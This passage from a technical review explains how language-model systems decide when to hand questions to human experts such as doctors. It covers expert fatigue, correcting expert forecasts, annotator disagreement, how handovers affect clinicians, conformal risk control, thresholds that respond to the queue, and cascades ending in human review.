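Here n is the number of graded replies of that type. The constant k is the variance of grades within a type divided by the variance of the doctor's true averages across types. With k = 10, five replies averaging 0.60 give an estimate of 0.73, and forty replies with the same average give 0.64.

Building such a record is expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid raters $9.17 per assessment, more than they paid for the general practitioner's answer. A record of only deferred questions is also biased, because it covers only questions that are hard for the model. If the operator later raises the threshold, easier questions will reach the doctor, and the old record will probably underestimate the quality of the doctor's replies. Sending the doctor a small random share of all questions would correct this bias but cause some unnecessary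 handovers.

A deferral rule can need little more than the type of question. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained rules to choose whether a classifier, radiologists, or radiologists who had seen the classifier's output should decide if a chest X-ray shows a given condition. A rule that knew only which of 14 conditions the question concerned was right 97.5% of the time, and adding the classifier's output or the image didn't improve on that. However, Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one composite expert, because different radiologists had read different images and each had read too few to support a separate rule. A clinic with ten doctors would also have too few readings from each doctor to train separate rules.

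### When the human's performance drifts

An average over months hides changes within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their method tracks such changes as follows:

1. A neural network converts the new case into a list of features.
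2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, combines these features with whether the expert's last checked answer was right.
3. The network produces a score for each possible label and one for deferral. The system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as every other score.
4. If the system defers and someone later verifies the expert's answer, the result goes into the network's input for later cases. If the system doesn't defer, the input keeps the last known result.

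Training uses Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, summed over the sequence of cases. During training, the network receives feedback after every case on whether the expert was right. This feedback isn't available once the network is in use.

The main test used small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy over 50 images followed the curves of three real annotators. They compared their method with ordinary learning to defer, which does not account for time. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

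| Simulated annotator | Ordinary learning to defer | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| No. 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| No. 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per annotator, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, where a simulated radiologist tired over each working day, the system's average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. They exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see.

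The last column of the table, the most useful one for a clinic, shows that most of the gain came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, and little from checking recent answers. Checking helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but even for a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy it added at most about 0.6 points. Needing little feedback is an advantage for free text, where grading a doctor's last reply could take days. A table of the doctor's average grade by hour of the shift might capture much of the benefit, though nobody has tested this with written answers.

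The system gets feedback on the expert only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. At any given moment, their simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases, whereas tired people may get worse mainly on the hard ones.

### Consulting an expert without adopting the answer

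A system can also correct the expert's answer before using it. In the method of Montreuil and colleagues for numerical forecasts, mentioned earlier,

final forecast = expert's forecast + correction

where the correction depends on how far the expert's forecast is from the system's own. The system settles the formula for the correction before it pays for the forecast, because the value of asking depends on how good the corrected forecast will be.

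For example, suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 3. An expert's forecasts run 2 degrees too high, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, so their mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. If asking adds a fee of 0.5, copying the expert gives a total loss of 5.5, and the system should never ask. If the system subtracts 2 degrees from the expert's forecasts, their mean squared error falls to 1 and the total loss is 1.5, half the loss from using its own forecasts.

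The system has to learn the correction from forecasts it has requested. Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert looks bad, and if the system then stops asking that expert, the correction never improves. The method counters this with a bonus for experts whose corrected error is still uncertain. It also combines a correction learned for each expert with one learned across all of them, which gives a new expert a reasonable starting point.

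On one stream of German weather data, the average cost including fees was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best method that copied the expert. The gap was smaller on a stream from Delhi, 2.59 compared with 2.64. The experts were other forecasting models or simulated sensors, so these results concern predictable machine errors.

With written answers, h would be the grade of the edited reply. The Rwandan general practitioners' answers were short and often left things out, so a model might edit them by keeping the doctor's decision and adding the missing warnings and instructions. The combined answer could be better than either alone. It could also be worse if the model's additions contradict the doctor, and having the doctor check the combined text would raise the deferral cost.

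### Questions on which people disagree

Experts would not agree on the answers to some questions, such as those on which the CataractBot doctors contradicted one another. If models are also uncertain about these questions, a deferral system will pick them out and send each to a single person.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that texts that divide people also tend to divide language models. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. The three researchers, all PhD students, classified the texts independently, as did 13 language models and a group of crowd workers, all with the same written instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Where the researchers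 disagreed, the models and the crowd workers were also more divided. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions.

Disagreement between models can therefore flag a question that divides people. Asking one model to predict how people will divide works less well, particularly if it has been trained to reason. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason with rewards for answers a program can check, with chat models built on the same base. Each model predicted what share of people would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. On texts where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer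 to the true share than the chat models in 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, where people mostly agreed, they came closer in 62%. One likely reason is that the training rewards a single correct answer. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Prompting the ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions on the divided texts in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Ni and colleagues also found that asking a model directly what share of people would apply a label worked much better than sampling its answer ten times and counting. A model may therefore give the same answer ten times to a question on which doctors are evenly split.

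We can calculate the value of one more opinion on such a question. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to fly next week, and a good answer is the one most of the hospital's doctors would give. The table shows how often one doctor, or the majority of several chosen at random, would give that answer.

| Doctors who favour the majority answer | One doctor | Three doctors | Five doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
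| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

If doctors split 60–40 on a question, a model that gives the majority answer 60% of the time does as well as one doctor, so a handover takes a doctor's time without improving the answer. Asking two more doctors and going with the majority would raise the chance of getting the majority answer by about five percentage points, which is unlikely to justify their time. It is also almost impossible to tell from one reply whether doctors are divided on the question. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, then after a single "yes", the 90% range for the share of doctors who would say yes is 22% to 97%.

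One opinion is much more useful if it comes from the person who decides the matter. If the surgeon who will examine the patient tomorrow decides whether the patient can fly, the surgeon's answer is right by definition, and the model can only guess at it. Where no single person decides, the result on clearer instructions suggests that doctors could instead spend their time agreeing on a hospital policy about flying. The model could then apply that policy instead of deferring the question.

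### How a handover changes the person

Every estimate so far assumes that people answer a deferred question as they would have without a model. Montreuil and colleagues explicitly assume that requesting an expert's answer doesn't change it. The assumption is reasonable for a weather sensor. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether it holds for clinicians.

Each of the 259 participants saw nine written cases from a set of 45 real patients. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to the patient's breathing problem, and chose treatments. They saw no model predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, half the participants saw all of the classifier's predictions. The rest saw only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing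 them with the true diagnoses, so the study tests how people react to a nearly ideal deferral rule. The table covers only the 28 predictions on which the classifier was mostly wrong.

| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
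| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

(An earlier version of the paper gave overall accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%.)

Withholding a wrong prediction restored clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost completely, but their treatment accuracy only partly. Clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had led to, but they missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong prediction. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant. The rise in missed diseases, from 39% to 46%, and the seven-point fall in treatment accuracy were not.

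Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found no disease. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making participants first confirm that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against disease. Alternatively, the predictions still on display may have drawn attention to the other diseases. That would matter less when a system defers a whole question, because the doctor then sees no predictions. Participants always saw the cases without a model first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the difference from the baseline.

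Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher after the model withheld its output than without a model, compared with 2 points higher among those who had used one. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Even so, doctors may learn to treat a handover as neutral.

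This evidence comes from a classifier and fixed choices, and written replies to patients may suffer less, or in other ways. Even so, the deferral rule should estimate h from answers that people gave after a handover. Suppose a model's expected grade on some type of question is 0.53 and a handover carries a penalty of 0.05. If doctors' replies average 0.62 when no model is involved, the net grade is 0.57 and the rule defers. If telling doctors that a model has declined lowers their average to 0.55, the net grade is 0.50 and the model should answer. An operator could also put the question in the doctor's ordinary queue without mentioning the model. That would be closer to the condition in which the clinicians did best, unless the doctor noticed that the queue held only questions the model had declined.

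### Sending guidance with the question

The opposite approach is to tell the person more. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) describe a method they call guided deferral. A language model reads reports of spinal scans and decides whether they describe a narrowing of the spinal canal or of the openings for the nerves. It handles the cases it is sure about and defers the rest, along with its estimated probability and the best reason for and against the diagnosis. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini proposed a method called learning to guide in 2023, which also supplies written guidance, but the clinician still decides every case.

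Strong and colleagues tested their guidance on the 30 predictions about which the model was least certain. The 20 participants were biomedical researchers who didn't specialise in the spine. They answered each case first, saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model, and could then change their answer. All 20 were more accurate with guidance than without it, and on average they were more accurate than the model alone. They were also more likely to choose correctly between their own answer and the model's than if they had always accepted the model's. But no comparison group reconsidered its answers without guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, and specialists might gain less.

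Sun and colleagues used a rule to determine when to send guidance, by assigning each question to the classifier, unaided radiologists, or radiologists with the classifier's help. The data came from up to ten radiologists who had read 324 chest X-rays with and without that help. The classifier alone was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the pooled radiologists with help 92.3%. Choosing among the three for each question gave 97.5% accuracy, with 38% of questions going to people. Choosing only between the classifier and unaided radiologists gave 92.0%, no better than the classifier alone.

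That contrast is surprisingly large, since help from the classifier raised the radiologists' accuracy by only 0.4 points. It could arise if help corrected many errors on some conditions and caused nearly as many on others, and Sun and colleagues found that help improved accuracy in some cases but not in all. They attribute the failure of the two-option rule to overfitting on a small dataset. On two larger sets of X-rays, where they simulated the effect of help, the two-option rule reached 95.0% and 95.3%, and the three-option rule reached 98.8% and 96.9%. The advantage of a third option is therefore consistent, but the estimate of its size with real readers comes from 324 images.

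For free text, the closest evidence comes from tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked 456 people with no experience of teaching mathematics to write replies to pupils' mistakes. Before writing, some received steps that GPT-4o had extracted from conversations containing expert tutors' replies, some received steps that expert tutors had described in interviews, and the rest received none. The steps from the conversations brought the novices' scores closer to the experts' than the steps from the interviews did. GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. It may have favoured replies that followed the steps it had extracted, although Cho and colleagues checked its scoring against experienced tutors' scoring.

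The main danger of guidance about a particular case is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Strong and colleagues warn of it, and the results of Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the harm. Clinicians' treatment accuracy rose from 76% to 81% when they saw the mostly correct predictions and fell from 62% to 50% when they saw the mostly wrong ones. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 12, guidance does more good than harm only if it is right more than about 70% of the time (12 ÷ 17). A model that defers the questions it is least sure of will often be less accurate than that on those questions.

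Having doctors answer before they see the guidance, as Strong and colleagues did, should reduce anchoring, but they then have to read some cases twice. General advice, like the advice Cho and colleagues tested, avoids anchoring because it tells people how to write a reply without proposing one.

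## Setting the threshold under an error limit and limited expert time

A hospital can often say how many wrong answers it would tolerate, even if it struggles to quantify the harm each one would cause. Conformal risk control uses such a limit to set the threshold. It needs a calibration set, a collection of past questions with graded answers that were not used to build the model or its confidence signal.

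### Conformal risk control

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, apply the method to models that write out their reasoning. The model answers each question 16 times, another model scores each line of reasoning, and the answers then vote with weights that depend on the scores. The confidence signal is the winning answer's share of the weighted vote. The procedure for setting the threshold works with any signal:

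1. Compute the signal for every calibration question and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Start with a threshold so high that the model answers nothing, then lower it gradually. The number of wrong answers that the system returns can only rise.
3. Stop before that number exceeds (n + 1) × limit − 1, where n is the size of the calibration set.

With 199 questions and a limit of 5%, the allowance is 200 × 0.05 − 1 = 9 wrong answers. The formula subtracts 1 in case the model also answers the next patient's question wrongly, which would make ten wrong answers to 200 questions, or exactly 5%. This assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the others, so that any of the 200 could equally well have been the new one.

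The same formula gives a minimum size for the calibration set. For a limit of 5%, a set of 19 questions allows no wrong answers, and with fewer than 19 the system has to defer everything. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 99.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. When Gu and colleagues randomly split a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH) 20 times, with a limit of 5%, Qwen3-14B returned wrong answers to an average of 5.0% of the questions, but the share was above the limit in 45% of the splits. A hospital that calibrates once could therefore easily end up slightly over the limit. Without the reserve, the average share of wrong answers exceeded the limit in 18 of 28 test settings, compared with 4 with it.

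### Wrong answers among all questions

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those sent to the expert. Dividing this share by coverage gives the selective risk, which is the error rate among the questions the model answers. If the model answers 40% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the selective risk is 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%. A patient who gets an answer from the model therefore has a 12.5% risk that it is wrong.

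The table shows how much the two can differ in the tests by Gu and colleagues, which all used a limit of 5%. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, and MATH-Hard is the hardest part of MATH.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers among all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 4.8% | 86% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 4.9% | 63% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-Hard | 4.6% | 45% | 9.8% |
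| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 4.7% | 28% | 16.8% |

Even a useless confidence signal satisfies the guarantee. Gu and colleagues derive the formula

coverage = (wrong answers among all questions ÷ share of drafts that are wrong) + accuracy × gap

where the gap is the share of right drafts that clear the threshold minus the share of wrong drafts that do. Suppose a model is right 72% of the time and the limit is 5%. If the signal says nothing about quality, the gap is zero and the model can answer 0.05 ÷ 0.28 = 18% of the questions. It gets 28% of those wrong, just as it would with no threshold at all. The limit holds only because the model hardly answers anything. Qwen3-1.7B, with the same accuracy on MATH, had a gap of 0.68, for which the formula predicts a coverage of about 67%. The table shows that it reached 63%.

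No available signal may be good enough to meet a strict error limit. On MATH with a 5% limit, Gemma-4-E4B deferred every question because all its samples agreed on a wrong answer more often than the limit allowed. Repeated sampling can't detect these self-consistent errors.

The procedure also works for answers graded from 0 to 1. The operator adds up the losses of the returned answers instead of counting the wrong ones, where each loss is 1 minus the grade. With 199 questions and a limit of 0.05 on the average loss, the total may reach 9, which could come from nine answers graded 0 or 45 answers graded 0.8. If a harmful answer can have a loss of 3, as in the earlier example of a harm penalty, the operator has to reserve 3 for the next question, and the total may reach only 7. Gu and colleagues proved the result for losses between 0 and 1 but tested only right-or-wrong answers.

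This procedure does not count mistakes by the person who answers the deferred questions. Adding them to the loss would break the procedure, because lowering the threshold would sometimes replace a doctor's poor reply with a better draft from the model. The total loss could then fall as well as rise, and the point where it first reaches the allowance would no longer separate safe thresholds from unsafe ones.

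### Limiting the error rate among returned answers

The selective risk has the same problem. A stricter threshold lowers the error rate among the remaining answers if it removes a wrong answer and raises it if it removes a right one. The rate can therefore cross the limit several times as the threshold moves, and a threshold may look safe on the calibration set by luck.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this can cause a published method, Linear Expectation Constraints, to exceed its error limit. The method picks the threshold with the highest coverage at which the number of wrong answers, plus one, is at most the limit times the number of answers. For an artificial distribution of questions, with 25 calibration questions and a limit of 20%, they calculated a true error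 rate of 20.8%. The excess is small, but it means the rule has no general guarantee. Several methods from 2026 try to provide one.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use an upper limit on the true error rate to choose the threshold, much as Jung and colleagues did for model judges. The chosen threshold then meets the target with, say, 95% probability. This is stronger than a guarantee about the average over calibration sets, and it takes more data. Dong and Shinnou try two formulas for the upper limit. The simpler one, due to Hoeffding, is

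observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of calibration answers above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The other, due to Clopper and Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution. To certify an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's formula needs 600 answers without a single error, while the exact formula needs 59. A correction for trying many thresholds raises both numbers.

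The difference showed on TriviaQA, where seven models answered in free text and semantic entropy was the signal. With a target error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's formula gave no acceptable threshold for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits. The exact formula gave one in every split for four models, which then answered between 57% and 72% of the questions and got about 4% of those wrong. For the weakest model, it gave one in only one split. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these results, because it requires a fixed list of thresholds and a correction for the list's length. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score without the correction.

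Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold meet the error limit on the calibration set with a small margin to spare. This excludes thresholds that pass by luck while a stricter one fails. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity. With a target of 15%, the average selective risk was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Coverage was 46.2% on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA, 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points higher than with Hoeffding's formula.

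Wang and colleagues start from a strict threshold, the anchor, and use a separate sample to certify that its error rate is well within the limit. They then calculate how far they can lower the threshold even if every additional answer is wrong. For example, suppose the limit is 20% and that at the anchor the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 36 wrong. Another 105 answers could all be wrong and the error rate would still be 141 ÷ 705 = 20%. The method then looks for the lowest threshold that adds at most 105 answers and meets the limit on the calibration set. With 95% confidence in the anchor's certification, the error rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit on average over calibration sets.

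This caution reduces the number of questions the model answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, Qwen2.5-32B answered 78% of the questions with a selective risk of 7.8%, well below the 20% limit. Under the earlier rule, which has no guarantee, it answered nearly all of them with a selective risk of 16%, also within the limit. Learn then Test, an older procedure that certifies the chosen threshold itself, had higher coverage than the anchor method in 51 of 60 comparisons.

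The next table compares results on free-text questions.

| Method | Test | Limit | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact upper limit | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 9.1% | 83% |
| Limit at every stricter threshold | CoQA, average | 15% | 14.3% | 46% |
| Certified anchor | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| Certified anchor | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 10.4% | 39% |
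| Earlier rule without a guarantee | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 19.9% | 35% |

The rows for Qwen2.5-7B differ by more than the choice of threshold can explain. The model answered 83% of TriviaQA with 9% errors in Dong and Shinnou's test, but could answer only 35% with 20% errors in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A likely cause is lenient grading by Dong and Shinnou, who counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. By that measure, the model was wrong on only 12.5% of all questions. It must have been wrong on well over 20% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, or the earlier rule could have let nearly everything through. The prompts and the selection of questions may also have differed.

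### Fixing the coverage first

An operator may know how many questions the staff can take and want to know what error rate to expect. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the coverage, the share of questions the system answers itself. To answer 60% of questions, the system sets the threshold so that about 60% of the n calibration questions clear it. If new questions are like the calibration questions, its coverage on them will be between 60% and 60% plus 1 ÷ (n + 1).

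A lower limit on the share of correct answers then follows from Bayes' rule:

share correct among answers = share of right drafts that clear the threshold × accuracy ÷ coverage

If a model is right on 70% of questions and 80% of its right drafts clear the threshold, then at 60% coverage, 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.6 = 93% of the answers it gives are right. The method uses a cautious estimate, from the calibration set, of the share of right drafts that clear the threshold. But it takes the model's accuracy directly from that set without allowing for sampling error, so the resulting limit is less certain than it appears.

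Xu and colleagues also built a signal from how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer. With that signal, an average of 75% of the returned answers were correct across six datasets, more than with any other signal they tried. The remaining 25% error rate may still be too high, even if it is known in advance.

### What every guarantee needs

All of these methods assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Gu and colleagues set the threshold for Gemma-4-E4B on GSM8K with an error limit of 5%, then tested the model on the harder MATH problems. It returned wrong answers to 34% of all questions. When they set the threshold on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the model deferred every question. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about equally accurate on the two sets, stayed near the limit in both directions, with error rates of 4.3% and 5.9%.

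Grading a few new answers fixes much of the problem. With an error limit of 10%, setting the threshold with 25 graded MATH problems reduced Gemma-4-E4B's share of wrong answers on MATH from 41% to 6%. It also reduced coverage from 99% to 19%, because the model is not good enough at those problems. A hospital that extends its system from cataracts to glaucoma could do the same if someone notices the change and grades the answers before patients receive them.

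The guarantee limits only the answers that the grader counts as wrong, so the grader must also be accurate. Suppose it passes 20% of unacceptable answers and never rejects an acceptable one. A limit of 5% then allows up to 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25% of questions to receive an unacceptable answer. A grader that is too strict wastes the expert's time by causing unnecessary deferrals. On MATH with a limit of 2%, Qwen3-14B deferred every question in 90% of the splits. Gu and colleagues trace this largely to exact matching, which rejected answers such as −0.25 when the reference was −1/4. These correct answers had high confidence, so counting them as errors used up the 2% limit.

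A system can avoid the assumption about new questions by continually adjusting its threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) allows the questions to change over time, even if an adversary chooses them in response to the system's past behaviour. The user gives a thumbs up or down after each answer, but the system gets no feedback on quality when it abstains. The algorithm keeps a weight for every threshold on a grid, picks a threshold at random with probability proportional to its weight, and reduces the weights of thresholds that do badly.

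One thumbs down gives information about many thresholds. If the draft had a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would also have returned it. If the system abstained, every threshold above the draft's confidence would also have abstained. Lee and colleagues prove that, with this extra information, the number of wrong answers beyond the target grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions make the bound only ten times as large. They tested the algorithm on TriviaQA and a second set of factual questions, with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, and it kept the selective risk under control when the questions shifted. Those tests checked answers against references, whereas a patient who receives a plausible but wrong blood sugar target would probably give it a thumbs up.

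### A threshold that moves with the queue

An error limit determines how many questions go to the expert, regardless of how many the expert has time to answer. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 messages a day and its limit gives a coverage of 63%, so the model answers 630 and doctors receive the other 370. If the doctors can answer only 300, the queue grows by 70 a day. Fixing coverage at 70% would match deferrals to the doctors' capacity on average, but the system would defer the same drafts whether the queue was empty or forty patients were already waiting.

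Saketos and colleagues give waiting a price and let the threshold respond to it. Their algorithm, KL-PBD (for "pessimistic Bellman deferral"), handles each question as follows:

1. The model answers and receives a confidence level. In the experiments it answers 20 times, and the level is the number of samples that agree with the chosen answer. With one more level for cases where it gives no usable answer, there are 21.
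2. From the expert's past replies, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of how often answers at that level are right.
3. It computes the marginal cost of a deferral, which is what one more question in the queue would add to the total cost.
4. It defers if the pessimistic estimate is below 1 − (marginal cost ÷ error cost).
5. When the expert answers a deferred question, the algorithm compares the reply with the model's draft and updates the record for that level.

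The rule in step 4 has the same form as the threshold for a constant handover cost, except that the cost now depends on the queue. With an error cost of 10 and a marginal cost of 1, the threshold is 90%. If a longer queue raises the marginal cost to 3, the threshold falls to 70%. A draft with an 80% chance of being right therefore goes to the doctor when the queue is short and to the patient when it is long.

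The marginal cost includes the expert's fee, the new question's wait, and the delay to questions that join the queue behind it. The new question may also take the last free place, forcing the system to send a much worse draft later. To add these up, the algorithm works backwards. It first calculates the cost of clearing a queue of each length at the end of the period, then the expected cost with one question still to come, then with two, and so on. This requires the rate at which the expert finishes questions and the frequency of each confidence level, both of which the system can observe without deferring anything.

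A threshold that moves with the queue does not enforce an error limit. When the queue is long, the threshold drops, patients receive drafts that the system would otherwise have withheld, and the selective risk rises. A hospital could set a minimum threshold, but patients would then wait longer on busy days.

### Why the estimate should be pessimistic

The system gets feedback on whether a draft was right only if it defers the question and the expert replies, which may take a while. This is the reverse of the feedback that Lee and colleagues assume, and it makes overconfidence much more dangerous than underconfidence.

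Suppose drafts at some level are right half the time, but the first four that the expert reviews happen to be right. The observed accuracy is then 100%, and a system that relies on this figure will start sending every draft at that level straight to users. It will receive no more reviews at that level, so it can't correct the estimate. If the first four are wrong instead, the system keeps deferring, and the additional reviews correct the estimate.

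KL-PBD avoids the trap by using the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the record. Let x be the observed accuracy over n reviews and T the number of questions in the whole period. The algorithm takes the smallest q for which

n × [x ln(x ÷ q) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) ÷ (1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising x would be if the true accuracy were q. For a period of 100,000 questions, 45 right answers in 50 reviews give an estimate of 0.56, and 450 in 500 give 0.81. With a threshold of 0.70, the system would defer questions at this level after 50 reviews but answer them itself after 500.

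These pessimistic estimates also go into the marginal cost, making future drafts look worse and free places in the queue look more valuable. The algorithm can therefore send a draft that the best policy would defer.

Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracy at every level from the start. If each accuracy differs from the relevant thresholds by at least some gap γ, regret grows in proportion to K log T ÷ γ, where K is the number of levels and T is the number of questions. Without such a gap, regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10,000 questions to a million multiplies the first expression by 1.5 and the second by 10, so regret per question shrinks towards zero in both cases. They also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these rates in general. Small gaps raise regret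 because it takes many reviews to tell whether a level with 71% accuracy is above a threshold of 70%.

### Experiments with a simulated queue

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm with Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and on MedMCQA. A simulated expert always gave the reference answer. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The queue held at most eight questions. In each round, one new question arrived and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question. Without a queue, these penalties would give a threshold of 75%. With the queue, the best policy's threshold is at most about 69%, and it falls as questions accumulate.

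On the two mathematics sets, agreement among samples was a useful guide to accuracy. A simpler policy did about as well there as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. It accounted for the queue but treated the share of agreeing samples as the probability of being right. An operator with a well-calibrated signal may therefore gain little from learning the accuracies.

On MedMCQA, accuracy hardly varied with agreement until all 20 samples agreed, and even then Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%. The simpler policy treated unanimous answers as certain, and its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of the algorithm. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's, so KL-PBD is more pessimistic than it needs to be in practice. A version that used the observed averages without any pessimism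 ran into the problem described above.

Algorithms that ignored the queue did about as well as KL-PBD when the expert could answer every deferred question before the next one arrived. When the expert was slower, KL-PBD generally beat them by a wide margin.

Real experts would complicate this in at least three ways. First, if the doctor is sometimes wrong, the threshold should be lower, and the algorithm would also mark a correct draft as wrong whenever it differed from a mistaken reply. Second, in free text, the doctor's reply becomes the reference answer, so a strict comparison would count good drafts that differ from it as errors. Third, the simulated expert takes as long over an easy question as over a hard one. Saketos and colleagues note that questions with low confidence may take longer to review, so deferring them would use more expert time than the simulation assumes.

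### A cascade that ends with a person

A larger model can answer some of the questions that would otherwise go to the expert. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, send a question first to a small model, then, if necessary, to a large one and finally to a human.

Their confidence signal is a form of P(True), the probability a model gives to a draft being correct. A statistical model, fitted to 100 graded questions, converts this signal into an estimated probability that the draft is right. It also gives a standard deviation, which is large when the estimate is unreliable. The cascade has three thresholds. If the standard deviation for the small model's draft is too large, the question goes to the human. Otherwise, the system returns the draft if its estimated probability is high enough and passes the question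 to the large model if it isn't. The system returns the large model's answer unless its standard deviation is too large.

The thresholds are chosen to keep this total low:

risk = probability of returning a wrong answer + compute cost + 0.1 × probability of asking the human

Whenever the system defers a question to the human, it receives the correct answer, adds the question to its training data and adjusts all three thresholds. The human was simulated and always right, and every question was multiple choice.

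Fanconi and van der Schaar ran Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. On two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and on MedMCQA, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model with only a human behind it. On MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, it had no clear advantage. They suspect that the confidence estimates were too poor there, and this is supported by a separate test in which the large model checked the small model's drafts, which costs much less than writing a new answer. On ARC-Easy, using these checks to choose which questions to pass on gave 118% more accuracy per unit of added cost than switching to the large model for everything. On MedQA the gain was 6%, with a standard error of 10 points. If the signal doesn't separate wrong drafts from right ones, the cascade often generates unnecessary second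 answers and keeps wrong drafts.

When deciding whether to call the human, the cascade uses only the standard deviation of the statistical model's estimate of the chance that the large model is right, and ignores the estimate itself. If the estimate is 40% with a small standard deviation, the cascade returns the answer without asking. Yet the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 1 for an error, so it should ask whenever the chance of a right answer is below 90%. The cascade also adjusts its thresholds using only questions that went to the human, without the pessimism that Saketos and colleagues found necessary for this kind of feedback.

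## Training a language model to defer by itself

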